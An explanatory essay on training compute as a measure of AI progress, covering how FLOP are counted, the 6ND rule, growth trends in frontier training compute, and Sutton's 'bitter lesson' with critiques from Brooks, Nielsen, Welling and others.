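# Training compute as a measure of AI progress, and the case that general methods beat built-in knowledge

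## Compute, data and algorithms, and the two claims about them

The amount of arithmetic, or computation, used to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems has grown enormously since the early 2010s, and the systems have become far more capable. Researchers connect these two facts through two different claims. The first is that training computation is the best single measure of AI progress. The second, called the bitter lesson after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is that methods that improve with more computation eventually outperform methods built on human knowledge of the task. People often make both claims together and then treat evidence for either as evidence for the other.

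### Models, training and inference

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question, and produces an output, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number that sets its strength. These numbers are the model's parameters, also called weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

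A model gets its parameters from training, not from people writing them in by hand. The model makes a prediction from an example, a formula turns the error into a number called the loss, and the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This repeats over a very large collection of examples. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, so a token averaged about seven tenths of a word. After pre-training, developers usually train the model further on narrower material or by rewarding good answers.

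Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, and the model applies them to the user's input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a person who asks for help planning a trip and gets an itinerary back.

Researchers mostly measure how good a model is with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. A benchmark might consist of several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, scored by the share that a model gets right. Some benchmark questions may have leaked into the training data, and the Safety Report warns that good scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Still, "progress" in this field usually means higher benchmark scores or lower loss on text that the model did not see in training.

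Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data are the examples the model learns from. Algorithms are the procedures, including the design of the network and the method for adjusting its parameters. Compute is the calculation that applies the algorithms to the data.

### Counting operations

People in the field use "compute" to mean an amount of calculation, the speed of a machine or the machines themselves. Training compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, likens such an amount to the distance of a journey, which stays the same even though the travel time depends on the vehicle.

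Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Floating-point numbers are a computer's usual format for numbers with a fractional part. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence training computation* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of such numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses a slightly wider definition, which also includes assigning a value (*Article 3*, as the European Commission publishes it). Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Some authors express an amount of compute as speed multiplied by time, much as a kilowatt-hour expresses energy as power multiplied by time. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

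The figure for a model's training compute also depends on which calculations are included. By convention it covers only the final training run. Developers usually make dozens or hundreds of trial runs beforehand, as Heim notes, so the figure is a poor guide to what a model cost to develop. The European Union's legislators chose a broader count in *Recital 111* of the AI Act, which includes all computation intended to improve the model before its deployment, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of artificial training data.

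For most language models a short rule gives the amount:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. If the model trains on the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training needs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the result is added to a running sum. This multiplication and addition take about 2 FLOP per parameter, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. The backward pass, which traces the error back through the network, takes about twice as many because it involves two calculations. An appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for observing the Earth, breaks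 these down. Calculating how the loss depends on a layer's inputs, so that earlier layers can be corrected too, takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Calculating how the loss depends on the parameter itself takes another 2, which brings the total to 6. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so it needs about 6 million operations for every token of training.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

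6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A machine that sustained one petaflop/s would need about 200 years for this run. A thousand such machines would need 73 days if they could share the work perfectly, but the training compute would be the same. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, about sixteen times as much as this run, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the Safety Report on the law-firm blog Inside Privacy.

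Inference uses only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10^11, FLOP for each token it writes. An answer of a thousand tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, and the training run took as much computation as 45 billion such answers. But a popular model answers so many questions that Heim thought most computation in AI probably went to inference even in 2021.

Under this rule, training compute depends partly on data. D is a factor in C, so training the same model on twice as much text doubles the compute. The total does not show how the developer divided compute between model size and data, or how good the data was. A model half the size trained on twice as many tokens would also use 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, as would the original model trained on the same amount of badly chosen text.

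The 6ND rule leaves out some of the work, such as part of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long passage. A fuller count in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) came to 1.12 times the 6ND figure for Meta's language model Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and 1.20 times for the version with 70 billion. The backward pass also doesn't always take exactly twice as much compute as the forward pass. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the ratio varies with the type of layer and with how many examples the network processes at once. For models called mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, N should include only the active parameters. These corrections are modest when the models being compared differ in training compute by a factor of a thousand or more.

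Estimates are less certain when a company does not publish N and D. Researchers can then estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the top speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page does this for ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days. With a top speed of 125 × 10^12 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the result is 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach between 30 and 50% of top speed, so a wrong guess about utilisation causes only a limited error. The error can be much greater when the hardware and duration are also uncertain. Epoch AI grades its figures by 90% confidence intervals, which extend a factor of 3 either way for the best estimates, a factor of 10 for the middle grade and a factor of 31 for the most speculative. Its figure for GPT-4,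 which OpenAI released in 2023, is in the most speculative grade.

### Search and learning

Extra operations improve performance only if a method can use them effectively. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) names search and learning as the two most important kinds of method for using computation this way.

Search means trying many possibilities and keeping the best. A typical chess position has about thirty legal moves. A program that considers every move must examine about thirty positions, or about nine hundred if it also considers every reply. Each further step multiplies the number again. Real programs skip many of these positions, but a faster computer still lets the same program look further ahead. It will usually play better as a result, even if the programmer learns nothing more about chess.

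Learning means adjusting parameters based on experience. Suppose the chess program has to judge which side is better in a position without looking ahead. It can play thousands of games against itself and, after each one, adjust its parameters so that its judgement of the positions in that game moves closer to the actual result. More computation allows more games and a larger network. The traditional alternative is to write domain knowledge into the program by hand, such as a chess master's rule that a rook is worth five pawns.

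Most of the computation for learning happens before a system is used, while most of the computation for search happens during use. A count of training compute therefore includes learning but largely leaves out search.

### Two separate claims

The measurement claim is that training compute tracks AI progress better than any other single input does. Data and algorithms could still matter a great deal, as long as no measure of either tracks progress as closely. *Recital 111* of the European Union's AI Act makes a weaker claim, calling training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

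The historical claim is that, in Sutton's words, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He means methods, such as search and learning, that are not tied to a particular task. The claim gives no formula for how good a system will be after a given number of operations.

Heim's article is a fair example of how the two claims get merged. He discusses the bitter lesson first among several ideas that favour compute as the main driver of more capable systems. The connection is natural, since methods that use computation should do better with more of it. But the fact that the winning methods can use a lot of computation does not settle whether the amount they used predicts how well they perform.

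The measurement claim could hold in a field where the historical claim is false. For example, every hospital's diagnostic software might combine a neural network with a large body of rules written by doctors. The accuracy of all these systems might rise predictably with training compute, measured in FLOP, while those with the most medical rules were the most accurate at every compute budget. General methods would then never overtake the systems with built-in knowledge.

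If general learning methods had replaced hand-written rules everywhere, the historical claim would hold. But researchers might still keep finding better ways to train, and if these improvements came irregularly and spread slowly between companies, one company could need a thousandth of the compute that another needed for the same result. A buyer could then learn very little about which model was best from a list of models in order of training compute.

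The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 comes close to being a real example of the second possibility. It is Sutton's first example and one of the best-known cases for the historical claim. It won by massive search, and Sutton says learning played no large part in it. Its training compute would have been close to nothing.

### What a good proxy needs

A proxy is something people measure in place of a quantity they cannot measure directly. Only the measurement claim involves a proxy, with training compute standing in for progress. Whether compute is a good proxy depends on four things.

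A proxy for AI progress has to be measurable, and compute meets this requirement better than data or algorithms do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that regulators can measure compute easily and before a model is built, and that outsiders can verify the figure. The quality of a data set and the cleverness of an algorithm have no comparable unit. The measurement must also be independent of the thing it stands for. When other information is lacking, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. It warns against using these estimates to analyze how compute and benchmarks relate, because the argument would be circular.

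The proxy must also correlate with its target, so the choice of target matters. Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, accept training compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities but call it a "very imperfect proxy" for the risk the model poses, since capabilities are only a proxy for risk. The range of compute being compared matters too. A threefold error makes little difference among models that span a millionfold range, but it may be larger than the whole difference between two rival models from the same year.

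Training compute and benchmark scores have both risen year after year, but this correlation alone is weak evidence that more compute caused the higher scores, because budgets and the number of researchers have risen too. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers hold the algorithm and the source of the data fixed and vary only the scale of training. They do this in work on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute.

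Finally, the link has to be stable over time. Heim and Koessler concede that compute becomes a less useful measure to the extent that scaling laws stop holding, for example because something other than deep learning takes over. Gradual change is a problem too. The European Union's legislators expected better algorithms to change what a given number of operations can achieve, and *Recital 111* provides for adjusting the legal threshold accordingly. According to the Safety Report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pre-training and from extra computation at the time of use. If the link changes at a known rate, compute can still be a useful measure once the change is corrected for, just as economists correct for inflation when they compare wages across decades. But the correction requires a reliable index, which is hard to construct for algorithms.

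## Why compute is used as the measure of AI progress

Researchers argued that computing power sets the pace of AI long before anyone had collected figures on it. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, compared the computers in AI laboratories with animal nervous systems and found the computers about a million times too weak. He thought this shortage of computing power distorted work across the field and explained its disappointing results.

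He based one estimate on the eye. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, and the eye can take in about ten images a second. He reckoned that the visual part of the brain has room for about a thousand layers of simple processing, each performing one operation, such as detecting edges. That makes 10,000 operations a second on images of a million points. The PDP-10, a typical computer at a large AI centre, took 160 seconds to perform one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced the gap to 100,000 times because a program can skip parts of a picture. For a second estimate, covering the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off every thousandth of a second, and got a gap of about a million times.

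Moravec compared AI research to the early days of flight. An aircraft with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can then improve a poor design by flying it. Similarly, faster computers would let AI researchers test schemes they could so far only argue about. He thought his colleagues avoided the subject partly because they feared for their funding, and partly because some of them wanted AI to resemble theoretical physics, where the main task is to find the right laws.

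A reply from later that month survives in the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power, though it concedes that the shortest path may well include a millionfold increase. It also argues that if brute force could solve vision, someone should have been able to demonstrate it already, because a slow machine can still run a working method once. By the essay's own numbers, a PDP-10 would take about 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to fully process one image. This is a good objection to the idea that only power was missing, but it is weaker against the argument from flight, because researchers who have to wait two days for each image can't try many methods.

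In 1976, Moravec expected a million dollars to buy the computing power of a human brain within ten years. By 1998 he had moved the date to the 2020s and raised the requirement about a hundredfold, to 100 trillion instructions per second (Albanie, 2025, *Reflections on 2025*). In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he also wrote that the performance of AI machines tends to improve at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. This went further than his 1976 essay, which had treated computing power as something AI needed, and came close to the claim that compute measures AI progress.

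### Reasons for counting compute

The modern case for measuring AI progress by compute begins with OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They wrote that algorithmic innovation and data "are difficult to track, but compute is unusually quantifiable", and that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many fields. They counted the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of one chip or the capacity of a whole data centre. Those figures would have been easier to look up, but Amodei and Hernandez expected the compute for a single model to correlate best with how powerful the best models are.

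Heim explains in *Transformative AI and Compute* that compute is easier to count than data or algorithms because it varies only in quantity. Any two amounts of compute can be ranked and compared as a ratio. Data and algorithms vary in several ways. For example, one collection of text might be larger and another more accurate, or one might be better for programming and the other for medicine, so nobody can rank them without first deciding what matters.

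Compute also reflects model size and the amount of data, since both are factors in the 6ND rule. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023) draws on research suggesting that developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing parameters and data at about the same rate. A hundred times more compute then means about ten times more parameters and ten times more data. Developers who follow this advice use similar ratios of data to parameters, so total compute gives a fair idea of both.

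Epoch AI used the same arithmetic to argue that compute limits progress more than data does, because the need for data grows only half as fast as the need for compute on a logarithmic scale. But a slowly growing need can still exhaust a fixed supply, so Epoch AI also cited an estimate that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030, and suggested that models could generate more training data.

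Progress in algorithms is harder to attribute to compute. Epoch AI pointed out that better software had contributed about as much as better hardware in several unrelated fields, including chess programs and programs that solve logical puzzles. This would be an odd coincidence if software improved only through flashes of insight. It would make more sense if some methods work only on fast machines, or if researchers need a lot of computation to find out which methods work. Growth in compute would then explain much of the progress in algorithms too. Epoch AI called this conclusion speculative. Even if it is right, it applies to all the compute that researchers use for experiments, and the usual figure for training compute covers only the final run.

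Another advantage of compute is that outsiders can often estimate it even when a company discloses little. In the podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, described how his team did this for Google's model Gemini Ultra. They estimated how many chips Google had and how long it had trained the model. Separately, they estimated how much compute a model would probably need to match Gemini Ultra's benchmark scores. Both methods gave about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, though Sevilla said the figure could be off by a factor of five. Because the second method relies on benchmark scores, the warning about circular arguments applies to this figure too.

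The same unit works for very different systems and periods. A speech recogniser and a program that plays Go have no test in common, but both perform additions and multiplications. OpenAI later extended its analysis back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network, and the database described in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* covers more than 3,700 models from 1950 onwards. The unit is not perfectly uniform. OpenAI counted each addition or multiplication as one operation whatever its numerical precision, and developers have since moved to less precise number formats that let the same chips do more operations.

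A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, because the developer has already chosen the number of parameters and tokens and reserved the chips. Outsiders find out later. Sevilla told Filan that the models companies are testing internally may use two or even four times as much compute as the ones they have released.

### Rival measures

The table compares training compute with the other quantities that people use to follow AI progress.

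| Measure | What it records | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic in the final training run | Does not reflect better algorithms or better data |
| Parameter count | Size of the model | Stays the same whether the model trains on 1 trillion tokens or 15 trillion |
| Dataset size | Amount of training material | Ignores the size of the model, and has no common unit for text, images and practice games |
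| Money spent | Cost of training | Changes with the price of chips, and companies publish little about it |
| Number of papers | Research activity | Gives a minor paper the same weight as a breakthrough, and misses work that companies keep secret |
| Benchmark scores | Performance on fixed tasks | Stop rising once models answer nearly everything correctly, cover only some tasks, and exist only after training |

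Money is the closest alternative to compute as a measure, since companies spend much of it on chips, but the amount needed to train a given model changes quickly. Sevilla told Filan that in 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model equivalent to OpenAI's GPT-2 for about $700. Karpathy estimated that the original cost about $100,000 in 2019, so the cost fell by a factor of about 140 in five years. Sevilla put the improvement in hardware at about 35% a year, which would account for a factor of about 4.5. The remaining factor of about 30 must come largely from better methods. Measuring compute instead of money removes the effect of chip prices but not the effect of better methods, which let a developer get the same model from less arithmetic.

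Benchmark scores measure performance directly, so they are the standard for judging inputs such as compute. However, they are hard to use as a general measure. Albanie, who evaluates AI systems for a living, complains that the systems are becoming general while every test remains specific. He worked with Epoch AI and others on a method that uses scores on many tests to estimate a single underlying ability statistically. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. An index like this is a better measure of a recent model's ability than compute is. But it can't rank a model that was never run on any of the tests, which excludes most of the systems in a history that goes back to the 1950s.

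### How fast training compute has grown

OpenAI's analysis covered 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. Where a publication gave enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations directly. One version of ResNet, another image network, needs 11.4 billion multiplications and as many additions to process one image, for a total of 22.8 billion operations. Including the backward pass triples this number. The network trained on 1.2 million images and went through them 128 times, which took about 10^19 FLOP.

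"AI and Compute" estimated training compute either by counting operations directly or from the chips used and the training time. Where possible, it used both methods as a check. For AlexNet, the hardware method gave about 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP and direct counting gave 4.7 × 10^17. The estimates were meant to be accurate within a factor of two or three, in a series that spans a factor of 300,000.

OpenAI concluded that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. If it had doubled every two years, the traditional pace of computer hardware, it would have grown only about sevenfold. OpenAI extended the analysis to earlier decades and found that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, though these older estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten.

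Heim's data in *Transformative AI and Compute* covered 57 systems up to 2021 and showed training compute doubling every 6.2 months since 2012. At that rate, compute grows almost fourfold in a year, compared with more than elevenfold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from the years after 2017. When Heim looked only at the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, his larger sample gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as OpenAI's result. In the following years, only three systems in his data used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, the largest in OpenAI's analysis. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) found that the compute used in the largest runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. OpenAI's rate would have produced about ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were exceptionally large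 for their time and came at the end of OpenAI's series, where outliers most affect the slope of a fitted line.

The measured trend also depends on how models are chosen. OpenAI included well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", so its line follows the projects that used the most compute. Heim looked for important or much-cited publications and for benchmark records, but left out one or two models designed to need little compute. Including them would have lengthened the doubling time from 6.2 months to about 7. The trend is a rough estimate, since one or two models out of 57 can shift it this much.

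Which projects' compute to measure depends on what drives progress. AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* points out that OpenAI's data cover only the projects with the most resources. Those data are the right ones if progress depends on what the best-equipped team can do, but are much less informative if it depends on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher. These two levels of compute can diverge for decades. According to Moravec's 1998 paper, as Albanie summarises it, the machines available to individual AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990. OpenAI's two-year doubling implies that the compute used for the best-known results grew about 30,000-fold over the same period.

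More recent estimates agree more closely. In 2022, the researchers who now run Epoch AI found that training compute grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022. In 2024, Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year whether it counted notable models, frontier models, the top language models, or the top models within leading companies. The latest figure, in *Trends in AI*, is fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year. Epoch AI dates models by their release, which adds a little noise. At this rate, if a model is announced a month late, its compute looks about 13% lower relative to the trend.

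### Cheaper chips and higher spending

Compute can grow because developers spend more or because each dollar buys more of it. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar by 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 × 1.49, or about 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth and cheaper computation for about a quarter.

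The shares of compute growth that came from higher spending and from cheaper hardware depend on which cost figures one uses. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. This figure is amortized, meaning it spreads the price of the chips over their working life. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year, spending would account for between 54 and 63% of that growth. On either set of figures, spending contributed more than cheaper hardware did.

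Much of the extra money has gone into larger clusters of chips. Epoch AI attributes 40 to 48% of the growth in frontier models' compute to the number of chips, depending on how many top models it includes. In a separate analysis, it attributes about another third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. This source of growth will probably run out, because a developer planning a very long run would do better to start later with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, a length that frontier training runs should reach around 2027.

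Chip prices and budgets follow trends, so researchers can use them to forecast compute. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. The organization projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Forecasting what a given amount of compute will achieve is much harder. A 2023 framework in an Epoch AI article combined trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms with an estimate of the compute needed for AI that would transform the economy. The article's central estimate was 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of a factor of about 1,000.

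Forecasts of compute have a mixed record. In 2018, OpenAI warned against being confident that its trend would stop in the short term. Within weeks, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon run into cost limits, and Lyzhov's figures support this. The slower trend has lasted much longer. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about the coming years in which the largest model of 2024 used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Filan noticed that this was exactly Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. Sevilla's best guess is that growth has been so smooth because companies scale up their training runs gradually, to avoid wasting a great deal of money on a huge run that fails.

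The supply of chips may make this pace hard to sustain. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 5-fold for frontier training compute. Longer training runs make up part of the difference, since training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If all three rates continue, frontier runs will have to make up the rest by increasing their share of the world's chips by about 40% a year. That share still has some room to grow, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

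## Sutton's argument and the conditions it depends on

Growing compute is also the starting point of the bitter lesson. Sutton published his essay in March 2019 and presented its lesson as a conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He relies partly on examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and partly on an explanation of why the same thing kept happening. The explanation comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

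1. The cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. A research project usually ends before this makes much difference, so researchers treat the available compute as fixed.
3. When compute is fixed, adding human knowledge of the task is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it helps at once.
4. The gains from added knowledge level off, while search and learning keep improving as compute grows.
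5. Adding knowledge takes time away from work on general methods, and it complicates a system in ways that make extra compute harder to use.

Conclusion: over a period somewhat longer than a research project, general methods that exploit computation win, and by a large margin.

Able researchers keep building knowledge into their systems, a choice that looks wrong later, because research projects are short. A researcher with three years of funding gets better results this way, and Sutton remarks that it is also more personally satisfying. The disadvantages appear later and often affect someone else.

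Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world is, so anything people write down about space, objects, other agents or symmetries will be too simple. He therefore expects the gains from built-in knowledge to level off, and recommends that developers build in only methods that let a system discover such knowledge for itself. This argument goes beyond his historical examples because it also predicts the outcome in fields where nobody has yet tried both approaches at scale.

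Sutton concedes that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks they usually do, for three reasons. Researchers who work on one have less time for the other, and they become committed to the approach they have invested in. A large laboratory could get around these two problems by employing both kinds of researcher. The third reason is that built-in knowledge makes a system less able to benefit from computation. The argument depends heavily on this point, because a designer who could add knowledge without that effect would have no reason to leave it out.

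### An illustrative model

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the premises fit together. Two systems take the same test, which has a maximum score of 100. The knowledge-based system scores 60 with today's compute and gains 2 points each time compute grows tenfold. The general system starts at 40 and gains 10 points. If x is the number of tenfold increases, their scores are:

Knowledge-based = 60 + 2x

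General = 40 + 10x

| Compute, relative to today | Knowledge-based system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 62 | 50 |
| 100 | 64 | 60 |
| 316 | 65 | 65 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 80 |

The scores are equal when 20 = 8x, so x is 2.5 and compute has grown by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316. That takes 8.3 doublings. The general system catches up after 16.6 years if compute doubles every two years, or after 3.8 years if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the recent trend in frontier models.

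A fixed gain for each tenfold increase is a reasonable assumption, at least over a limited range, but a score with a maximum cannot keep rising this way indefinitely. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) says that large language models need about ten times more data and compute for each equal step down in loss, and concludes that Sutton's lesson therefore needs some qualification. It also warns that nobody really knows how a given fall in loss relates to the abilities people care about, such as translation quality.

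The model also shows why a sensible researcher might choose the approach that eventually loses. If compute doubles every two years, it grows 2.8-fold over a three-year project, and the knowledge-based system finishes with 60.9 points to the general system's 44.5. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the knowledge-based system still leads after three years, by 63.9 to 59.6, but the general system overtakes it within another year.

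The faster crossing depends on higher spending, which Sutton's essay leaves out. He attributes the growth of compute to its falling cost. At the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI reports, cheaper chips alone would take 14.4 years to provide 316 times the compute. To get there in 3.8 years, a developer would also have to spend about 70 times as much on training.

### When the conclusion fails

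If compute stops growing early enough, the general system never catches up. In the model, if growth stops after a hundredfold increase, the knowledge-based system stays ahead by 64 points to 60. In *A Better Lesson*, his reply published six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) wrote that Moore's law was slowing. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip moving from one year to twenty. With a twenty-year doubling time, the two systems in the model would draw level after 166 years.

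Michael Nielsen, who wrote notes on the essay as a self-described "non-expert outsider", agrees that the bitter lesson will gradually lose force as Moore's law fades. But he guessed that computation per dollar could still increase by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through advances such as specialised chips and three-dimensional chip designs. That would be far more than the model requires. So far, the compute used in frontier training has kept growing quickly despite the slowdown Brooks described, largely because companies have spent more. But spending can't grow indefinitely, so Brooks's objection may still prove correct later.

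The conclusion also fails if the two systems improve at similar rates. The crossing point depends heavily on the difference between those rates. If the general system gained 4 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10, it would need ten billion times today's compute to catch up, which would take 66 years if compute doubled every two years. If the knowledge-based system also gained 10 points, it would keep its 20-point lead until it reached the top of the scale. Sutton's concession leaves open this possibility that knowledge gives a system a better start without slowing it down later.

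Physics may provide real examples of problems where built-in knowledge helps. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating the behaviour of particles on a grid of points, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the symmetries of the problem. A symmetry is a change that doesn't affect the result. Rotating a molecule, for example, doesn't change its energy. Cranmer says that learning without this structure seems to take much more data and compute, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. These were comments on Twitter rather than measurements, but Rezende's suggestion makes sense, because an exact symmetry remains true however large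 the model is, while a chess master's rule of thumb is only roughly true and a stronger program will eventually do better without it.

Someone who needs a result before the crossing should also ignore the lesson. A company that must deliver a product in two years would choose the knowledge-based system at either growth rate in the model. Nielsen complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years, which doesn't help anyone decide what to do in the meantime. He guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's methods would have lost badly to Deep Blue, the 1997 chess champion, if someone had tried them on that year's computers. He sees Deep Blue as a hybrid of massive search and expert chess knowledge, and thinks hybrids often do better than either approach alone.

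Sutton's argument also depends on how well the score matches the goal. Both lines in the model measure performance on one test, and the general system wins only in the sense that it scores higher on that test. *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, an issue of the newsletter Dynamically Typed that collects early replies to Sutton, quotes Katherine Bailey's argument that the lesson fits fields such as speech recognition, where the measure and the goal are the same. She thinks it fits less well when the goal is as vague as "solving intelligence".

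### Scarce data

In the model, the general system is assumed to always have enough data to learn from. As a rule of thumb, 100 times the compute requires about 10 times the data, so 316 times the compute requires about 18 times the data. If only 10 times the data is available, the general system can follow its line up to about 60 points. After that, extra compute will raise its score by less, and it may never reach the knowledge-based system at 65.

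Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, centred his reply to Sutton on data, as quoted by Clark (2019) in *Import AI 143*. Welling regards the trade-off between bias and variance as the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. Bias is the error that comes from wrong assumptions in a model, and variance is the error that comes from chance quirks in a particular set of examples. If a model has to predict house prices from floor area using only five sales, a straight line is too simple but will give sensible predictions. A flexible curve can pass through all five points exactly and still be wildly wrong between them. With five million sales, the flexible curve predicts better because the quirks average out, while the straight line is still too simple.

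Welling concludes that developers with plenty of data don't need to build in many assumptions, while those with too little must fill the gaps with human knowledge. His example is self-driving cars, which he thinks need built-in assumptions such as an understanding of physics. So he and Sutton can agree about what happens when data are plentiful, but they differ over how often they will be.

A remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, fits both views. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes him as saying that most methods that stop helping at large scale are "extra training data in disguise". A network with a built-in symmetry doesn't have to learn it from examples, which saves a certain number of examples. That saving matters a great deal to a developer with a thousand examples and very little to one with a billion. Sutskever said "most (not all)", so some built-in structure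 may keep its value at large scale.

More data of the same kind may not be enough, though. In a talk, Keivan (2026) presented a small experiment comparing how well two models predicted physical motion. One was a transformer (the kind of network behind most current language models) with a million parameters. The other was a graph neural network with 60,000 parameters, whose design assumes that a system consists of separate things that affect one another. On test cases like those in training, the transformer was more than twice as good. But when the starting conditions should have kept all the motion in a plane, it predicted movement out of the plane. It had fitted the examples very well without learning the rule that produced them. A larger model trained on more varied examples might not fail in the same way, but the result illustrates Welling's worry about cars, which also face situations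 that are rare in their training data.

Sutton's main answer to a shortage of data is for a system to produce its own. His first two examples, chess and Go, are ideal for this. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, published by ICLR Blogposts, points out that a game program can generate unlimited games of uniform quality and select which positions to learn from. But someone has to write text before a system can learn from it. Welling also hopes that learned models can make up for missing data, and he expects general AI to need model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how its surroundings respond and uses this knowledge to plan. But while a chess simulator needs only the rules, a useful simulator of city traffic needs a lot of physics and a good account of how people drive. If engineers write these in by hand, they are building domain knowledge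 back into the system through the simulator.

### Human ingenuity in other places

Brooks mainly objects that deep learning moved human knowledge to other parts of AI development instead of removing it. People design the network, choose the training procedure, and collect and label the examples. He calls it "sleight of hand" to leave this work out.

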